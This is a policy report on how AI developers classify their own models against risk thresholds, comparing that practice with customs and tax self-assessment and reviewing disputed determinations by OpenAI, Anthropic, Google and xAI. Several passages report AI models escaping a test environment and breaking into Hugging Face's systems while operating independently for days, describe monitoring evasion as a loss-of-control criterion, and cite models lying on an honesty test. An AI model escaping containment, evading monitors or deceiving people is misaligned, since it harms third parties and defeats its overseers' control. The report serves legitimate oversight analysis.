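# How well self-assessment works when AI developers judge their own models against risk thresholds

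## What does it mean for a developer to classify its own model?

In self-classification, the regulated party decides which legal or risk category its own product, income or model falls into. Customs services and tax authorities have relied on it for decades because they cannot open every container or check every set of accounts. The companies that build the most capable AI models now do much the same. They write down which abilities would make a model dangerous, test new models for them, and decide whether a model has reached the risk threshold. If they decide it has, expensive safeguards and delays follow. Some legal duties now also depend on the company's own assessment.

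Customs is the clearest example of self-classification. An American importer of sweaters knitted from cotton and acrylic must classify them by whichever fibre weighs more. The ordinary duty is 16.5% for cotton and 32% for acrylic, so when the blend is close to half and half, a difference of a few grams can nearly double the duty. An officer may send a sample to a laboratory, but customs relies on the importer's classification for most shipments.

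To file an income tax return, a self-employed plumber adds up the year's takings and decides which costs count as business expenses. An employee has far less to decide, because the employer tells the tax authority what it paid. This is an example of third-party reporting, in which someone other than the self-assessor sends information directly to the authority.

A developer with a newly trained model is like a self-employed plumber filing a tax return, in that no employer or bank sends the government a second set of figures. The developer holds the model, the tests and the results. It also mostly writes the categories, whereas an importer has to classify goods under a tariff written by governments. The developer sets capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability, and publishes them in a safety framework along with the safeguards it must add or the limits it must accept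 if a model crosses them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with such a framework, nine of which had set capability thresholds.

### How a determination works

A determination is the developer's formal decision that a model does or does not meet a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the procedure in more detail than most such frameworks. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, with two thresholds in each area. A model meets the High threshold if it makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and the Critical threshold if it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars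 in damage.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI classifies a model as High if, for example, it can automate a whole attack against a reasonably well-defended target. A model is Critical if, with no human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important real-world systems and build working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal. OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many", so someone has to judge.

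The developer must first judge whether a model needs testing at all. OpenAI's procedure applies to every frontier model the company plans to release. It also applies to agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) that the company will only use internally, if they are a substantial step up in ability. Doubtful cases go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders.

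Testing starts with automated evaluations. For each one, staff set a score in advance that would suggest the model may have reached the threshold. Scores depend heavily on elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability. OpenAI's testers are supposed to use the highest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best available scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps). The company still treats the result as a lower bound, since someone may later find a better elicitation method.

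Comparing the results with the threshold requires judgment. Staff put the scores into a Capabilities Report, and the advisory group weighs them along with everything else it knows, including how far it trusts the tests. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend safeguards, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which might mean expert attempts to misuse the model, laboratory studies or outside evaluators. If the automated scores stay low, the group may end the assessment there, without any requirement for review by someone outside the company.

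OpenAI's group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. The same person decides whether to release the model, appoints the group's members and chair, and can act without waiting for the group. A board committee can review the decision and the board can reverse it, which is a real check, but like the others it is internal to the company.

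The classification determines which safeguards a model needs and when. A model classified as High needs safeguards before release and tighter security during development. A model classified as Critical needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The 2025 document contained no detailed standard for Critical safeguards and required OpenAI to halt further development until it had one.

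OpenAI applied this version in the summer of 2026, but it is unlikely to last. In August the company announced that it was rewriting the document. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of it dates from 2023. There is also some doubt about who does the work. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

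Other developers define their thresholds differently. In the policy versions that METR compared, Anthropic paired each threshold with its own set of required safeguards, and Google DeepMind defined "Critical Capability Levels" as the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm along a given path. Google DeepMind had levels for misalignment as well as misuse. Anthropic has since changed its policy.

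### Lies, mistakes and who pays for them

A determination can be wrong because the developer was dishonest or because it made an honest mistake. An importer who enters mostly acrylic sweaters as cotton is lying if he knows what they are made of, but not if he relied on a supplier's faulty label. For a developer, dishonesty might mean hiding a bad result or choosing weak tests in the hope of a low score. An honest mistake might be using a test that failed to reveal an ability the model had. The public can't tell the two apart, because in both cases it reads that the model is below the threshold. They need different remedies, because the threat of a fine may discourage lying but does little for a team that has done its best with a poor test.

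The direction of the error matters at least as much. Under-classification means placing a model, good or income in a less burdensome category than the facts warrant, whether by mistake or on purpose. In customs and tax, it hurts the treasury and competitors who paid in full. With an AI model, it could hurt a hospital whose systems an attacker shuts down or people injured by a weapon, most of whom have never dealt with the developer. The developer may also face lawsuits or a damaged reputation, but it would bear far less than the whole loss.

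Over-classification is the opposite error, and its burden falls first on the developer. OpenAI's actions in 2026 give some idea of how large that burden can be. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, was Critical, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. This was a precautionary classification, in which a developer treats a model as over the threshold because it cannot rule out that the model is. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all runs of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that the company's monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The same announcement disclosed a two-week pause in one kind of training,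 although this cannot all be attributed to the classification, because OpenAI was also responding to an incident in which another of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

A developer's classification also affects its users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, warned that the extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including the work of people defending computer systems. These interruptions bring added protection only if the rating is correct.

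A developer could also overstate a model's danger on purpose, say to impress investors, but it has a stronger incentive to understate it. A high classification brings the developer immediate delays and computing bills, while most of the harm from a wrongly low one would come later and fall on other people. This incentive is a reason to want more than the developer's word, though it doesn't prove that any particular developer has skewed its classification.

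### Where the law relies on the developer's answer

Several laws now build on these assessments. They require the developer to count the computing used in training, which determines whether the law applies, and, separately, to judge how dangerous the model is.

The unit of the count is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. A common rule of thumb puts the training total at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens this gives

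6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Such a model is over the European line of 10^25 and under the American one of 10^26.

| Law | What triggers it | What the company assesses for itself |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Training above 10^26 operations; the main duties also need annual revenue above $500 million | Whether it is covered; its own danger thresholds, and whether a model meets them |
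| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same two figures, for models that someone develops, deploys or operates in New York | The same |
| Illinois SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Being a large frontier developer | Catastrophic risk, with an outside audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 52 | Training above 10^25 FLOP | Whether to notify the European Commission, and whether to contest the label "systemic risk" |
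| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) and 6(4) | A system for a use on the Act's high-risk list | Whether the system is exempt |

A developer can easily count the computing power used to train its model, but anyone else would need its training records. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of SB 53, which requires the developer to include later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the count, so a model that started below the threshold can end up above it. The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, considering whether outsiders could verify them.

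SB 53 leaves more of the judgment about danger to the company. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it sets and assesses its own thresholds, and then comply with it. The statute does define the catastrophic risk those thresholds must address, as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. This is much less harm than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses in its own definition, so a model could in principle fall below OpenAI's High threshold and still pose a catastrophic risk under California's definition. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which it described as applying the relevant parts of its approach to the Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026).

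SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law, describes the design as trusting companies to manage the risk and disclose their evidence while government bodies check their claims. The design has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to the report.

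The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law, including the good-faith exception. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, therefore advises companies to start by assessing whether they qualify as frontier developers. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state, but the Act lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts for it, none of which describes what a model can do. The rules for reporting serious incidents are stricter. The 72-hour deadline starts when the developer determines that an incident has happened or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has, so the developer gains nothing by delaying its determination.

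Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that the European rules on models became enforceable on 2 August 2026. Under Article 51, training a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP creates a legal presumption that it has "high-impact capabilities" and so carries systemic risk, which brings extra duties. Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the European Commission once the model meets the condition or the developer learns that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, but unlike in California, a public authority, the Commission, makes the final decision on classification. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative.

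Article 6 of the EU AI Act concerns uses of AI more than models. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses. Under Article 6(3), a company selling a system for such a use may conclude that the system is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but not if it profiles people. Article 6(4) requires the company to document that conclusion before the system goes on sale and to show it to national authorities on request. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments from 2026, kept this self-assessment but delayed the high-risk rules for the listed uses until December 2027.

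Customs and tax authorities seldom rely on the self-assessor's word alone. They can issue an advance ruling, which is a binding answer, given before the event, on how they will classify a described case. They can penalise a false or careless classification, but only if someone finds it. They can also use an audit, in which someone who did not make the self-assessment examines it with access to the underlying records. New York's legislators dropped third-party audits from the final version of the state's AI safety law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. OpenAI has begun to admit outside assessors voluntarily. In November 2026 it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, including METR, would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company.

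## What have developers decided about their own models, and who disputes it?

Since 2025, developers have published determinations about whether their own models crossed risk thresholds, some of them against the company's immediate interest. Critics dispute many of these. In some cases they argue that a model crossed a threshold although the developer says it did not, or won't say. In others they accept the classification but disagree with the developer about which safeguards it requires. In a few cases they can't find a determination at all.

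| Model | What the developer decided | What critics dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, May 2025) | Could not rule out the weapons threshold, so added safeguards | Whether Anthropic weakened its commitments around that time |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI, February 2026) | Treated as High in cybersecurity | Whether High required a further safeguard |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, February 2026) | Below the AI research threshold | Whether a staff survey could support that |
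| Gemini 3 Deep Think (Google, February 2026) | An earlier model's evaluations applied | Whether it was a new model that needed its own |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model (OpenAI, July 2026) | Sol was High; no public answer on the other | Whether they were Critical |
| Astra (OpenAI, August and September 2026) | "Cannot rule out", then Critical | Why OpenAI published no risk tiers under its other framework |

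### Safeguards without a firm answer

The earliest case is Anthropic's precautionary classification of Claude Opus 4. The company's safety framework at the time, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and all of Anthropic's previous models had run at level 2. The relevant threshold concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In later documents, Anthropic asks whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to obtain and use a chemical or biological weapon. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections*, the policy required level 3 if a model reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it.

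Opus 4 did so much better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on key tests that Anthropic could not rule out the need for level 3 protections, though it did not say the model had crossed the threshold. The company added filters that check what users ask and what the model answers, a bounty for people who find ways around the filters, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy the model's very large files. Anthropic kept the option of removing the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

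Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of weakening its promises around the time of this release. The complaint is more about the commitments than the classification.

A firm answer took much longer. In April 2026, when Anthropic published the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview, it still found it hard to be confident whether that model passed the chemical and biological threshold. By September, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the new model did. If it had waited for certainty, it would have gone without these safeguards for at least most of a year.

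### A survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic has drawn more criticism for deciding that its models had not crossed a threshold, especially the one for AI research. Until February 2026, a model crossed that threshold, called AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Such a model needed level 3 security and a written case that set out the risks of the model pursuing the wrong goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

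The tests for this threshold had stopped being useful by the time Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. In one test, the model has to make low-level code run faster. Anthropic set the threshold for this test at a 100-fold speedup and estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to reach 300-fold. Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold with the standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one. It also passed most of the other tests. Anthropic could no longer use the tests to show that the model was unable to do a researcher's job, although passing them didn't prove that it could do the weeks of loosely defined work the job involves.

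The determination therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could do it already. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". It reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and it gave the final result as none out of 16.

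METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, concludes that the same survey provides little evidence about the overall risk. The lowest probability employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as under 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% and one who put it at zero would have given the same answer. The survey's title named the threshold, and one table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied a higher risk. METR learned from Anthropic that one of those five had never directly answered the question, so "none" was not an accurate summary. METR expected Anthropic to correct this in its report.

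METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. With only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have disagreed. The review was not fully independent, because Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it made no redactions. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose comments appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, also objected to the survey, citing possible groupthink and social pressure among employees. He didn't expect the model to be dangerous either.

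Anthropic probably got the right answer here by a weak method. The weakness matters more as models approach the threshold, and the company already described itself as being in a "gray zone". Anthropic gained little from answering no, though. A yes would have required level 3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which Anthropic published.

In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a policy with a different threshold, which is crossed when AI has sped up research enough to compress two years of progress into one. In April it judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed this threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. The model's abilities had grown faster than the previous trend, which the company attributed to causes other than AI doing the research. When Anthropic surveyed staff again, one of 18 participants thought the model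 could already replace an entry-level researcher, according to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*. In September Anthropic still assessed this risk as low for Mythos 5.1 and reported that METR's outside tests were consistent with its view.

The September document also reports that a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range Anthropic associates with its second tier for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed to have become too easy for models and the people being manipulated were simulated. These are fair reasons to distrust a score, but in 2025 the company treated an unclear result on weapons as a reason to choose the higher classification, and here it left the classification open.

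### When the rating is agreed but the duties are not

In November 2025, OpenAI described its model in the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* system card as very capable in cybersecurity but below the High threshold, and predicted that models would cross it in the near future. Three months later, in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI announced that it was treating its new coding model as High, its first such rating in cybersecurity. A model can reach that threshold by automating either whole attacks or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice.

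OpenAI relied on three tests, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the company's thresholds on all of them. One was a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. In another, the Cyber Range, the model must carry out complete attacks on a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios and its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, passed 8, though a single success in 16 attempts counts as a pass. The third, CVE-Bench, measures how consistently a model can break into web applications.

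OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because the model wasn't consistent enough, yet the two models scored 87% and 90% on CVE-Bench. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap was about three attempts out of 102, which is a very small difference if that test was what separated the models.

Other evidence pointed towards a lower rating. OpenAI regards passing all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for High, because the simulated networks lack active defenders. Irregular, an outside security company, tested the model on a separate set of multi-stage attack scenarios, and it solved none. OpenAI still rated the model High because it could not rule out that level of capability. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, set up automatic monitoring of conversations, and required frequent users of the riskier functions to verify their identity.

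The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, didn't contest the rating. At that rating, OpenAI's framework also called for protection against the model itself acting deceptively or sabotaging work inside the company. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the group's claim that OpenAI had released the model without this protection and had therefore broken a commitment that California's SB 53 makes binding.

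OpenAI replied that its framework was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require the extra protection only for models that combine High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy, but admitted that it had no robust test for it and relied on substitutes. A spokesperson said that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the judgment. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, answered that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article giving the Midas Project's own account, reports that Mowshowitz and another critic, Steven Adler, reached the same conclusion.

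OpenAI classified the model as having dangerous cyber ability because it could not rule that out, but it concluded that the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it could not properly measure that either. The system card contains some evidence against the second conclusion. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis. Under a "cannot rule out" standard, this would at least have counted as evidence, although hours of progress on a security problem are not the same as acting alone inside a company's network. OpenAI monitored the model's internal use only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not have been adequate if the safeguard had applied.

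OpenAI's reading may have been the intended one, but the company published it in the same document that announced the release. Gallagher points out that no independent body could settle the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex before the model shipped. By contrast, when an importer thinks a tariff heading is ambiguous, customs or a court decides what it means. The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but it would not confirm or deny an investigation.

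Anthropic has also had to clarify its higher chemical and biological threshold, which covers models that give "significant help" to expert-backed teams in creating new weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic conceded that on a very literal reading, that model and many others already meet the threshold, because they make such teams more productive in general. The company said it meant a much bigger step, comparable to continuous access to a world-leading expert, and that it would probably revise the text. This reading is sensible, since a threshold that nearly every model passes is useless. But Anthropic, like OpenAI, chose its interpretation when it already had the test results.

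### The question OpenAI left open

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Outsiders quickly asked whether the models had reached the framework's Critical threshold, which would have required OpenAI to halt further development.

*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Calvin as saying that the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it met the criteria for OpenAI's Critical threshold, and asking whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought a plain reading of the framework would say it did. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's specific questions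 about this, but said it was conducting a thorough review with external advisers and would publish a technical report.

OpenAI could defensibly have argued in July that the unreleased model did not meet the Critical definition, but it didn't. The definition covers unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and Johnston himself doubted whether the flaws in this incident were serious enough to qualify. On 7 August, OpenAI gave a partial answer, saying it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High rather than Critical. It did not name the unreleased model, which Calvin had asked about.

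Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that the usual safeguards were off during the incident as part of the testing procedure, and that OpenAI believes they would have prevented it. That may well be true, but it doesn't settle how the model should be classified. A capability threshold concerns what the model can do without such safeguards, which is why OpenAI's testers are supposed to use versions that almost never refuse.

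The incident also weakened OpenAI's argument from February. The models reportedly operated independently for days, so Johnston asked where the safeguards for long-range autonomy were now. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards, which is part of what a Critical rating would entail, but it didn't say whether the rating applied. Outsiders therefore have no example of how OpenAI interprets its own threshold.

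### Astra

OpenAI was much more open about its next model, Astra. It announced its "cannot rule out" conclusion in August, the day after reaching it. The conclusion was based on expert assessments and a few days of test results.

OpenAI published the evidence for the firm rating on 1 September. It reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing much less text, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. OpenAI also had experts lead tests against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in both and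 built attacks that ran commands on the machine or took full control of it.

This is strong evidence of dangerous ability, but it doesn't exactly match the threshold. The definition refers to "many" critical systems and flaws of every severity, while the tests that OpenAI described in September concern browsers and an operating system. OpenAI said it based its conclusion on its investigation as a whole, but didn't explain how it had applied those words. It seems to have read them broadly, against its own short-term interest, which is to its credit but doesn't resolve the July question.

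The rating and the July incident delayed Astra by some weeks. OpenAI kept some larger training runs for future versions of Astra on hold after the two-week pause ended. It restarted the main one on 28 August, but was still holding back some smaller experiments in September. It planned to give only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber functions at first.

OpenAI itself also judged whether the new safeguards were good enough, and decided they were. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests that used tricks to get around its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve got past the model's refusals, but other safeguards were in place to catch them. Astra was released by mid-September, so the highest rating in the framework had delayed it by weeks.

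It isn't clear who made the August decision, given the disputed report that OpenAI had broken up its preparedness team at the end of July. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the work went to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biology and for cybersecurity. OpenAI doesn't dispute that it divided the work this way, but says that the people who lead this research all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

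Critics can reasonably worry that people inside product teams now judge whether the product is dangerous, and that no single group sees the whole picture. One could also argue, as TNW does, that a central team's warnings are easy to ignore and that assessors learn more by working beside the engineers. OpenAI made its most burdensome determination about a week after the reported break-up, so the change can't have removed its ability to reach a positive result. But a model as strong as Astra is a poor test of the new arrangement, which would matter most for a borderline model with a launch date. Nobody outside OpenAI can see how it handles such models.

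### Determinations that outsiders can't find

The dispute over Astra is about a different document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet the Californian and European rules. The framework sets out three risk tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control (when people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down). It also covers harmful manipulation, but without worked-out tiers. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the system cards for the three major releases since May: a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself, and Astra. The Midas Project therefore alleges at least three violations of SB 53.

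OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with the law. It calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and says the newer document explains how its practices match specific regulations.

The missing tier hardly matters for cybersecurity, because Tier 3 repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word, so anyone can work out where Astra belongs. It matters more for loss of control, because the Midas Project says that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for it. A model reaches Tier 2 if it roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. After the Hugging Face incident, outsiders probably wanted to see the loss-of-control classification most.

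The framework's wording gives OpenAI some discretion. OpenAI promises to use the tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and describes most of those for loss of control as exploratory. It also says it reviews the tiers in each category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. The public can't tell whether OpenAI assigned tiers and kept them private or never assigned them. A court would have to decide whether either would break the law.

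In Google's case, the dispute is over whether an update required a new determination. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult reasoning. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar patterns, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's framework calls for an evaluation when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher reports that when the Midas Project asked for one, a spokesperson said Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. Google later said it had also run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the launch was safe.

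A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher, a critic, infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. Google may have done all the necessary tests in private, but a score more than twice as high looks like a material increase on any ordinary reading.

xAI's framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time, and said the limit didn't apply to a coding model. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time. One score just under the limit proves nothing, but an auditor would probably want to see how xAI ran the test.

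### How much the record can prove

The best evidence for self-assessment is that developers have sometimes put their own models in a more burdensome risk category without proof that the models belonged there. Anthropic did this with Opus 4, and OpenAI did it with GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra. A company that only wanted low classifications could easily have used its inconclusive tests as an excuse. Astra is the weakest example, because OpenAI made the decision while journalists and legislators were already asking about its last incident.

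All three developers' decisions still allowed a release, however. They show that a developer will sometimes accept extra safeguards and a few weeks' delay, but not that it would give up a product. The stakes were higher under Anthropic's original policy, because finding that a model had the relevant abilities could have forced a slowdown. According to Gallagher, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design that policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked those abilities. Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result.

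The silences count against self-assessment because self-classification only works if the assessor gives an answer that others can check. In July, and again over the missing tiers, outsiders had a specific question that OpenAI had the information to answer, but they could not get a direct reply. This doesn't prove under-classification. A company in the middle of an investigation may have legal reasons to say little, and OpenAI's private answer in July may have been correct.

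None of this yields an error rate, because calculating one would require knowing each model's true category and comparing it with the developer's answer. Nobody can measure the ability to help make a weapon the way a customs laboratory can weigh the cotton in a sweater. METR's review of Opus 4.6 probably comes closest to establishing a model's true category, but it relied on months of public use after the release.

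A precautionary rating is especially hard to judge right or wrong. "Cannot rule out" describes the developer's evidence, so it can be an honest statement about a model that later turns out to be harmless. Safeguards also make the rating harder to check. If nobody ever builds a weapon with Opus 4, the filters may have worked, or the model may never have been much help. A developer's mistake in placing a model below a threshold may also go unnoticed if the model does no visible damage.

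Anthropic also changed the research threshold between February and April 2026, so its refusals to declare it crossed in those two months were judgments against different definitions. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the company changed its definitions again in August. Counting these decisions together would therefore give a misleading error rate.

The known cases are also a skewed sample. They include the ratings developers chose to announce and the omissions a watchdog happened to notice, while negative determinations that nobody questioned get little attention. Unreleased models are even harder to count. Outsiders could ask about the unreleased model from July only because OpenAI had disclosed its part in the break-in.

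## How accurately can an honest developer place a model?

Even if every developer reported in good faith, some models would end up in the wrong category. Fair readers may interpret a threshold's wording differently, or the tests may overstate or understate what the model can do. Nobody has measured how often this happens with frontier models. The evidence suggests that an honest developer can reliably tell when a weak model is below a threshold, but that even careful assessors who have seen the same records can disagree about a model near one.

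### Reading one threshold closely

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a useful example because the company has explained its wording at length and its models are now close to the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two ways to cross it. One is that the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. This requires that Anthropic "observe or expect" double the earlier rate of progress, that automated research is plausibly a substantial cause, and that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

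"Double the rate" is easy to misapply because AI progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, an ordinary year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, which together make a 9-fold gain. A year at double the rate contains two years of such progress, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81-fold. A reader who expected 18-fold would declare the threshold crossed far too early. It was also unclear what had to double. The February version referred to compressing two years of progress into one, and readers told the company that this could mean either that models improve twice as fast or that researchers get twice as much done. Anthropic (2026) chose the first meaning in April. The two can differ a lot, since researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers.

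Readers can also disagree about the baseline. Anthropic compares current progress with the fastest rate it saw over at least three model generations "in the absence of significant AI contributions", so someone has to decide when AI's contribution became significant. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and used March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. Many programmers already used AI to write code in those months. A reader who counts that help as significant would choose an earlier baseline and might then find a larger acceleration.

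The phrase "observe or expect" can also be read in two ways. A cautious reader counts a good forecast of doubled progress as enough, while a literal-minded one may want to see the doubling in the data first. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, which is close to expecting to meet it.

METR's best estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably caused most of the increase. The threshold is 2 times, so the best estimate is about at the threshold and the range extends to both sides of it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the same figures that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.

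Even evaluators with access to internal records were unsure where Anthropic's models stood. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public is much less able to judge.

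### How vague are the other frameworks?

Anthropic's policy is one of the more specific ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

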